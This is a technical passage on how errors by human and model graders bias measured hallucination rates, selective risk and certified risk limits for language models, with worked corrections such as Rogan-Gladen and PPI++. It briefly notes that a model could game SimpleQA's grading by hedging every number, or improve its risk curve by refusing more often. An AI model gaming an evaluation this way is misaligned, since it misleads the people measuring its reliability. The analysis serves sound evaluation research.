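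A slightly stricter grader that moved some answers from correct to partly correct would make the model seem to hallucinate less. In the 100-question example, the hallucination rate is 50% when the grader marks the 10 partly correct answers as partly correct. It would have been 20/30, or 67%, if the grader had marked them correct, and 75% if it had marked them wrong.

Grading mistakes matter more in this formula when the model is accurate, because the denominator is small. If a model answers 95 questions correctly, answers 2 incorrectly and declines 3, a grader that rejects 2% of the correct answers raises the hallucination rate from 40% to 57% and the selective risk from 2% to 4%.

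Jackson and colleagues repeated the test ten times for some models and report that the index had a standard deviation below 0.005. This figure is presumably on a scale from −1 to 1, since changing one grade moves the published index by 0.017. The low deviation shows only that the result is repeatable.

### Hedges and several guesses

The grading prompts for SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience both illustrate their rules with sample answers. The table compares how they treat doubtful and incomplete replies, using only cases from the prompts or papers.

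| Reply | SimpleQA | AA-Omniscience |
|---|---|---|
| The right answer with an expression of doubt | correct | no example |
| A wrong answer with an expression of doubt | incorrect | no example |
| Several guesses, one of them right | incorrect | not attempted, if the reply first says that it doesn't know |
| Part of the answer, without comment | incorrect | incorrect or partly correct |
| Part of the answer, admitting that the rest is missing | not attempted | no example |
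| A number slightly more exact than the reference | correct | correct or partly correct |

Grading choices for answers that contain several guesses can change the measured risk substantially. If the 10 partly correct answers in the 100-question example all had the form "it could be X or Y", grading them as incorrect would give a selective risk of 30/90, or 33%, at a coverage of 0.9. Grading them as not attempted would give 20/80, or 25%, at a coverage of 0.8. Either rule is reasonable, because a reader learns something from "X or Y" but can't act on it without checking.

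Both prompts contain examples that are hard to reconcile with each other or with the stated definitions of the grades. SimpleQA's definition would put an incomplete answer that contradicts nothing under "not attempted", but its prompt marks "Malia" incorrect when the question asks for both of Barack Obama's children. AA-Omniscience's prompt marks "100.2 million" for "100 million" correct, but "28.1 million" for "28" only partly correct because it gives too much detail. It also marks "1.5" for the software version "1.5.0" incorrect because it is incomplete, though the paper's table lists a rounded number as partly correct. Different model judges may resolve these conflicts differently.

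One SimpleQA rule rewards vague answers. When the reference is "120k", the answer "100k" counts as incorrect, but "around 100k" counts as not attempted. A correct answer still counts as correct when hedged, so a model that put "around" before every number would turn some of its errors into refusals without losing any correct answers.

Later papers have adapted SimpleQA's prompt and changed its rules in the process:

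- *Cortex* (2026) grades incomplete answers incorrect, and answers too vague to make a factual claim as not attempted.
- *Evaluating Large Language Model with Knowledge Oriented Language Specific Simple Question Answering* (2025) describes incomplete answers without contradictions as not attempted.
- *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) tells the judge to ignore hedging words and to treat even a random guess as an attempt. It accepts any answer that "covers" the correct one, which a judge might take to include a list of guesses.
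- *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) counts a question as not attempted whenever the judge fails to return a valid grade.

The last rule counts a failure of the grader as a refusal by the model. This lowers the measured coverage, and it also lowers the measured risk if the answers the grader fails on are wrong more often than the others.

### Refusals that count as errors

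A grader with only two labels has no separate label for "I don't know". Exact match and token F1 will nearly always mark it wrong because it shares no words with the reference. A model judge's label depends on its instructions, which vary. *The Illusion of Progress* counts refusals as hallucinations, while Valjakka and colleagues count them as free of hallucination. In *The Illusion of Progress*, Llama's 692 refusals on NQ-Open add 19 percentage points to its measured error rate, even though selective prediction is supposed to encourage declining.

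The effect on a risk–coverage curve depends on where the refusals fall in the confidence ranking. A refusal is often a stock phrase, and a model may assign a high probability to every word of it. A score based on token probabilities would then rank the refusal among the most confident answers, where an error raises AURC the most. If all 10 refusals in the 100-question example ranked first, the measured risk at a coverage of 0.1 would be 100%, although none of those responses gave a wrong answer. If the grader instead counted refusals as correct, the measured risk at the same point would be zero, and a model could improve its curve by refusing more often.

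Removing the refusals before ranking the answers avoids both problems. The curve for the example would stop at a coverage of 0.9, because no threshold can recover an answer the model never gave. Somebody still has to identify the refusals, and some replies contain both a refusal and a claim. If a model says it doesn't know the names of Obama's children but adds that he has three, the reply counts as incorrect under SimpleQA's grading prompt. If the model adds that he has two, which is true, the reply counts as not attempted.

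## Correcting for grader error, and what risk guarantees then cover

A researcher who knows how often a grader errs can invert the formula for measured risk to recover the true risk. The idea comes from epidemiology, where Rogan and Gladen used it in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee and colleagues apply it to model judges. The correction is right on average if its assumptions hold, but it is imprecise at the low risks that matter most for selective prediction. It can also increase the error in the estimate if the grader's error rates were measured on a different kind of answer.

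### The Rogan–Gladen correction

People first label a calibration set, which is a sample of answers that the grader has also graded, and use it to estimate the grader's q₁ and q₀. Solving the linear formula from the theory section for the true risk gives

estimated risk = [measured risk − (1 − q₁)] ÷ (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Suppose a system gives 1,000 answers at a cautious threshold and the grader marks 67 of them wrong, a measured risk of 6.7%. On 200 correct and 200 wrong human-labelled answers, the grader has q₁ = 0.95 and q₀ = 0.90. The corrected estimate of the risk is (0.067 − 0.05)/0.85, or 2%.

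All three inputs have sampling error. Write M for the measured risk, r for the estimate, n for the number of accepted answers, and m₁ and m₀ for the numbers of labelled correct and wrong answers. The delta method, a standard approximation, gives

variance = [M(1 − M)/n + r² · q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + (1 − r)² · q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] ÷ (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

The 95% margin in the example is 3.9 percentage points, almost twice the estimate. Nearly four fifths of the variance comes from uncertainty about q₁, because almost all the accepted answers are correct and a small error in the estimated false rejection rate applies to every one of them. Uncertainty about q₀ contributes less than a thousandth of the variance.

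The simple interval runs from −1.9% to 5.9%. Lee and colleagues use an adjusted version, which adds a few imaginary successes and failures to each count and cuts off impossible values. It runs from 0% to 5.6%, which is too wide to show whether the system meets a 5% limit. But it contains the true value, while an interval that ignored grading errors would run from about 5.2% to 8.3% and miss it.

Lee and colleagues also give a rule for dividing a fixed number of labels between correct and wrong answers. Here it would put about 363 of the 400 labels on correct answers, which reduces the margin to 3.2 points. It also requires fewer wrong answers, which can be hard to find. If only 2% of the accepted answers are wrong, people would have to read about 10,000 of them to find 200 wrong ones. In practice, most of the wrong answers will come from questions the system would have declined, and the correction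 then assumes that the grader treats these the same way as accepted wrong answers.

The corrected intervals have their stated coverage when the assumptions hold. In simulations with q₀ = 0.7, q₁ = 0.9, 1,000 test answers and 200 labels, Lee and colleagues' 95% interval contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time, while the uncorrected interval almost never did except near the crossover, where the grader's mistakes cancel. On real votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' replies, the corrected intervals contained the true win rate in 95–99% of random splits and were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

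The estimate can also be negative. The account of the Marburg outbreak in the previous section had a measured risk of 5.6%, below the checker's false rejection rate of 9.5%, so its corrected risk would be −4.8%. At the crossover, a risk of one third for the grader in the example, the raw figure is already right on average, so correcting it only adds noise.

The same method extends to three or more grades, such as correct, incorrect and not attempted. It then requires estimating how often answers with each true grade receive each of the other grades, or six error rates for three grades and twelve for four. In Lee and colleagues' simulation with six grades, the correction removed most of the bias, but the standard error for one of the middle grades more than tripled.

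### Checking only the answers marked wrong

When risk is low, people can get a better estimate by reading the 67 accepted answers that the grader marked wrong. They would confirm that 18 are wrong and reinstate the other 49, which are false rejections. The estimate is then 1.8%, which is 0.2 points too low because nobody read the two wrong answers that the grader marked correct.

Once false rejections are removed, the measured risk is q₀ times the true risk, so the understatement is small when the true risk is low and grows as it rises. At full coverage, with 30% of answers wrong, people would have to read 305 of every 1,000 answers, and the measured risk would be 27%.

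Reading a random sample of the answers marked correct gives an upper bound on how many wrong answers the check has missed. If people read 200 of these 933 answers, they would probably find no errors. In that case, they could be 95% confident that at most about 1.5% of the 933, or 14 answers, are wrong. The risk on these 1,000 answers would then be at most 3.2%. The two checks together take 267 labels, a third fewer than the correction above, and give a much narrower range.

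Every answer accepted at a coverage of 0.2 is also accepted at 0.3, so checking all the marked errors up to 0.3 also corrects the curve at every lower coverage. To compare two confidence scores, people should check the marked errors that either score accepts. If they check only one score's answers, that score will look better simply because its false rejections have been removed. The people checking should also not know that the grader rejected the answers, since that might influence borderline decisions.

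### Combining human labels with the grader's marks

If people are going to label 400 answers, they could instead draw those 400 at random from the accepted answers and ignore the grader. If 2% of the accepted answers are wrong, the 95% margin of error would be about 1.4 points, compared with 3.9 points from the Rogan–Gladen correction.

Lee and colleagues show that this is a general problem at low risk. Even if the judge can grade unlimited answers, the corrected estimate beats human labelling of a random sample only if the judge is accurate enough, and the accuracy required depends on the risk. For a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity, both must be at least 85% when half the answers are wrong, but at least 98% when 2% are wrong. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena met this condition, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, another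 test of preferences.

Prediction-powered inference starts from the human labels and uses the grader's marks to make the estimate more precise. In terms of risk,

estimated risk = H + λ(G_rest − G_sample)

where H is the error rate that people find in a random labelled sample, G_sample is the grader's error rate on that sample, and G_rest is its error rate on the answers people did not label. If the grader fails more answers in the sample than elsewhere, the sample was probably harder than average, and the formula lowers the estimate. The original method sets λ to 1. A later version, PPI++, chooses the value that makes the estimate most precise.

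Suppose people check 400 of 1,000 accepted answers and find 8 errors (2%). The grader had marked 30 of those 400 wrong (7.5%) and 37 of the other 600 (6.2%). *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives a formula for the best weight, λ. Here λ is about 0.27 with plenty of unlabelled answers, or 0.16 with only 600. Using 0.16, the estimated error rate is 2% + 0.16 × (6.2% − 7.5%), or 1.8%.

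The best λ is small because most of the answers the grader marks wrong are actually right, so its marks are a poor guide to the real errors. When the grader is nearly useless, λ approaches zero and the method relies almost entirely on the human labels. The Rogan–Gladen formula becomes unstable in that case because it divides by a number close to zero.

The table compares these methods on 1,000 accepted answers with a true risk of 2%. The margins are simple approximations that only cover sampling error.

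| Method | Human labels | Average estimate | 95% margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader alone | 0 | 6.7% | 1.5 |
| Rogan–Gladen, 200 labels of each kind | 400 | 2.0% | 3.9 |
| Random human labels alone | 400 | 2.0% | 1.4 |
| PPI++ with the same random labels | 400 | 2.0% | 1.3 |
| People check the answers marked wrong | 67 | 1.8% | 0.8 |

In this example, PPI++ improves only slightly on human grading alone. The improvement would be larger with a better grader, a higher risk or many more unlabelled answers.

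### Why error rates need checking within confidence bands

A researcher drawing a whole curve would like to label one sample from all the answers and use it to correct every point. Each method can fail when used this way, for different reasons.

Prediction-powered inference fails because the accepted answers contain a smaller share of errors than the labelled sample does. At full coverage in the running example, 30% of answers are wrong and the grader marks 30.5% as wrong. Subtracting that half-point difference from the 6.7% measured at the cautious threshold gives 6.2%, but the true risk is 2%. Lee and colleagues found the same kind of bias in a simulation where the calibration and test sets had different accuracies. The Rogan–Gladen estimate stayed unbiased because q₀ and q₁ were the same in both sets.

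The Rogan–Gladen correction fails when q₀ and q₁ change with confidence. In the theory section's example, the confidence score is unrelated to correctness but ranks short answers higher. The grader passes 98% of correct short answers and 80% of correct long ones, an average of 89%, and it never passes a wrong answer. The true risk is 20% at every confidence level.

| Answers given | Measured risk | Corrected with q₁ = 0.89 | Corrected with q₁ for those answers |
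|---|---|---|---|
| All | 28.8% | 20% | 20% |
| Short half only | 21.6% | 12% | 20% |

Correcting with the average rate gives the right answer at full coverage, where a researcher would probably check it. For the short half, the measured risk was 1.6 points too high before the correction and is 8 points too low after it. The corrected curve therefore shows the risk falling from 20% to 12%, when the true risk is 20% in both cases.

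Correcting the AUROC causes the same problem. The useless score has a true AUROC of 0.50 but a measured AUROC of 0.59. Reversing the shrinkage formula, which assumes that the grader's mistakes are unrelated to confidence, raises the estimate to 0.63, further from the true value.

Lee and colleagues suggest estimating separate error rates for short and long responses, correcting each group and then combining the results. The same approach works for bands of confidence, but it requires many more labels. With 200 labelled correct answers, the 95% margin on a q₁ of 0.95 is 3 points. Dividing those answers among ten bands leaves 20 in each, and the margin grows to nearly 10 points. A few wide bands are more realistic, with most of the labels at the confident end. If only one threshold matters, it is simpler to draw the labelled sample at random from the answers accepted at that threshold.

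### Reusing one calibration set for several models

Human labels are expensive, so researchers may want to measure a judge's error rates on one model's answers and apply them to the next model. Fiedler studied what happens when the judge's error rates differ between the two models.

If both models use the same q₀ and q₁, the corrected difference between them is the raw difference divided by Youden's J. A judge with J = 0.5 therefore doubles whatever gap it reported, including any part that comes from treating the two models differently. When model A is corrected with model B's rates, Fiedler finds that the error in A's estimated accuracy is

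[θ_A · Δq₁ − (1 − θ_A) · Δq₀] ÷ J_B

where θ_A is A's true accuracy and each Δ is A's rate minus B's. Suppose A's true risk is 2%, and the judge passes 90% of its correct answers but 95% of B's. With the same q₀ for both and J_B = 0.85, A's corrected risk would be nearly 6 points too high.

Real differences can be larger. Claude Opus 4.7's false rejection rates, given earlier, were 7% for Gemma's answers and 16% for Mistral's.

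Fiedler's main case study compares Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test. Two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, saw each question and the model's reasoning with the final answer letter removed, and decided whether the reasoning led to the right answer. This task is quite different from grading free-form answers against a reference, but the hidden letters give the true accuracy of both models. A third of the questions served as the calibration set.

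On biology questions, Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen. The table gives the estimated gap in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Method | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Raw grades | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
| Rogan–Gladen, Qwen's error rates for both models | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) |
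| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | +13.7 (+4.2 to +22.4) |

The raw grades put the weaker model ahead, and the shared correction made this false lead two to three times larger. Fiedler describes the correction as a sign reversal because the weaker model has a confident lead after it, but the correction did not change the sign.

The arithmetic for Mistral Large, as judge, shows how this happened. It passed 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers and 60.5% of Qwen's wrong ones. It passed 69.9% of all Gemma's answers. If it had passed Gemma's correct and wrong answers at the same rates as Qwen's, only (0.699 − 0.605)/(0.988 − 0.605), or about 25%, of Gemma's answers would have been correct. Gemma's true accuracy was 76.6%. The judge had passed only 74.6% of Gemma's correct answers, so the formula counted the judge's false rejections as Gemma's errors.

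Using separate error rates removes the false confidence, but J for Gemma's answers was only 0.09, and the intervals are too wide to be useful. PPI++ gets the direction of the gap right but overstates its size. Because Mistral Large's grades are such a weak guide to whether Gemma's answers are correct, PPI++ relies heavily on the labelled third of the questions, and Gemma probably happened to do better on those than on the rest.

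Fiedler recommends estimating J for each model, and the difference ΔJ between models, before sharing any calibration. In biology these estimates would have given a clear warning, because the 95% interval for ΔJ excluded zero under both judges. In mathematics the intervals for ΔJ included zero and so gave no warning, but the shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind under one judge and 5.7 points behind under the other. The intervals for both of those gaps excluded zero, although the models' accuracies differed by only 0.3 points. An interval for ΔJ that includes zero may only mean that the sample was too small to detect the difference.

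Measuring ΔJ requires labels for both models, so the check itself takes most of the labeling effort that sharing was meant to save. Sharing reduces the total effort only if the rates turn out to be stable and the researcher goes on to test many more models of the same kind.

### What a promised risk limit covers

Some methods, including the one used in the label-flipping test from the theory section, offer a guarantee that selective risk will stay below a limit, such as 10%. They choose the most permissive threshold that passes a statistical test on a calibration set of graded answers.

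A common test uses the Clopper–Pearson bound, which is the highest error rate compatible with the number of errors observed. For example, 29 accepted answers with no errors give 95% confidence that the error rate is below 10%. *SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) lists COIN, a 2025 method for selective question answering, among those that use this bound.

The test counts whatever the grader marked wrong, so the promise covers risk as graded. Setting the measured risk in the Rogan–Gladen formula to the promised limit α shows what it implies for true risk:

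true limit = [α − (1 − q₁)] ÷ (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* reports the label-flipping test, which used a 10% limit and 500 random splits of a multiple-choice science benchmark. The second column below comes from the formula and the others from the paper.

| Calibration labels flipped | True limit implied by a graded 10% | Average risk | Coverage | Splits over the 10% limit |
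|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 7.0% | 84.9% | 11% |
| 1% | 9.2% | 6.5% | 83.0% | 6% |
| 5% | 5.6% | 2.8% | 56.6% | 0% |
| 10% | 0% | 0.2% | 8.5% | 0% |

Random flips therefore made the system too cautious, and they did not cause it to break the limit more often. (Even with clean labels it broke the limit in 11% of splits, when the method had promised at most 5%. That row matches the paper's plain baseline with a single threshold. The hierarchical method itself answered 47.8% of questions and never broke the limit.)

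A lenient grader has the opposite effect because it hides errors, as the theory section explained. If q₁ = 1 and q₀ = 0.8, a measured risk of 10% corresponds to a true risk of 12.5%, so when a method certifies the risk at 10%, the true risk is a quarter higher than the certified level.

Real graders can be far more lenient. At the error rates that Llama-3-8B showed when judging Mistral's answers under the factual prompt, a 10% limit on the risk measured by its grades would permit a true risk of 39%. More calibration answers would make the estimate of the measured risk more precise but would not correct the grader's errors.

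A graded limit is stricter than it looks if it is below the crossover and looser if it is above. In the running example, the crossover is 33%, so a graded limit of 10% corresponds to a true limit of 5.9%. If a grader never rejects a correct answer, its crossover is zero, so every limit certified with it is too loose.

### Making the promise apply to true risk

The most direct solution is for people to label the calibration set, which takes fewer labels than one might expect. In the hierarchical study, Llama-3.1-8B could answer 28% of the questions on a new multiple-choice test when its threshold was chosen from 50 labelled examples, 56% with 100, 68% with 250 and 70% with 500. With 25 examples it could answer none, because even 25 correct answers out of 25 do not establish at 95% confidence that the error rate is at most 10%. A 5% limit at the same confidence requires at least 59 accepted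 answers with no errors.

If that is too expensive, people can lower the graded limit by multiplying it by q₀. This is always conservative because it ignores false rejections, which raise the measured risk. For a grader with q₀ = 0.8, a graded limit of 8% ensures a true risk of at most 10%. Using the lower end of q₀'s confidence interval allows for uncertainty in the estimate. With 200 labelled wrong answers, the lower end is about 0.75, so the graded limit becomes 7.5%.

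Having people recheck the calibration answers marked wrong can then recover coverage, because it removes the false rejections. The reduced limit allows for the false acceptances. As before, q₀ has to apply to the answers the system would accept. If the grader is most lenient towards confident answers, a q₀ measured on all the wrong answers will be too high.

Even with perfect labels, the guarantee depends on future questions resembling the calibration set. In the hierarchical study, prompting Qwen3-4B to reason step by step while keeping the old threshold raised its risk to 20.3%, twice the limit. Recalibrating brought the risk down to 6.7% but cut coverage from 67% to 36%. In a separate test with a larger share of hard questions, the single-threshold method exceeded its risk limit in 47% of splits.

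### Judges that may abstain

A model judge can also abstain from grading an answer when its uncertainty is high, leaving that answer to a person. SCOPE does this for judges that choose the better of two responses. It runs the judge on the pair in both orders and averages the two probabilities that the judge prefers response A. An average near 0.5 means that the judge has no clear preference or that its choice depends on the order. SCOPE measures uncertainty as the entropy of the averaged probability and accepts the verdict only if this entropy is below a threshold.

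To choose the threshold, Badshah and colleagues compare the judge's verdicts with human preferences. If the judge makes k mistakes among the n verdicts it gives on the calibration set, the threshold qualifies when

k − αn ≤ −1

Under a 10% limit, a threshold with four mistakes qualifies only if it accepts at least 50 verdicts. The method picks the qualifying threshold that accepts the most verdicts.

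At a 10% limit, the average error rate over 1,000 random splits was between 9.7% and 9.9% on all three main test sets. Coverage ranged from 25% for a small judge on MT-Bench to 98% for a larger one on RewardBench. The guarantee covers only the average, so some individual splits will have exceeded 10%. The researchers also removed the comparisons that people scored as ties, which are probably where abstaining matters most.

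SCOPE does not grade single answers as right or wrong, which Badshah and colleagues leave to future work. Its measure of uncertainty would need replacing, because a single answer can't be presented in a second order. The guarantee would also have to be much stricter to be useful for selective risk. Suppose a judge with an error limit of 10% graded all 1,000 accepted answers in the running example, of which 20 are wrong. If it made 100 mistakes, all by marking correct answers wrong, the measured risk would be 12%. If the 100 mistakes instead covered all 20 wrong answers and 80 correct ones, the measured risk would be 8%, and every answer marked wrong would actually be correct. If the judge accepted everything, it would make only 20 mistakes, and the measured risk would be zero.

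The measured risk also depends on how ungraded answers are handled. Suppose the judge grades 900 of the 1,000 answers perfectly and leaves the other 100 ungraded, including 15 of the 20 wrong ones. Excluding those 100 gives a measured risk of 5/900, or about 0.6%, even though the system gave those answers to its users too. If people grade the 100 ungraded answers, the measured risk is the true 2%.
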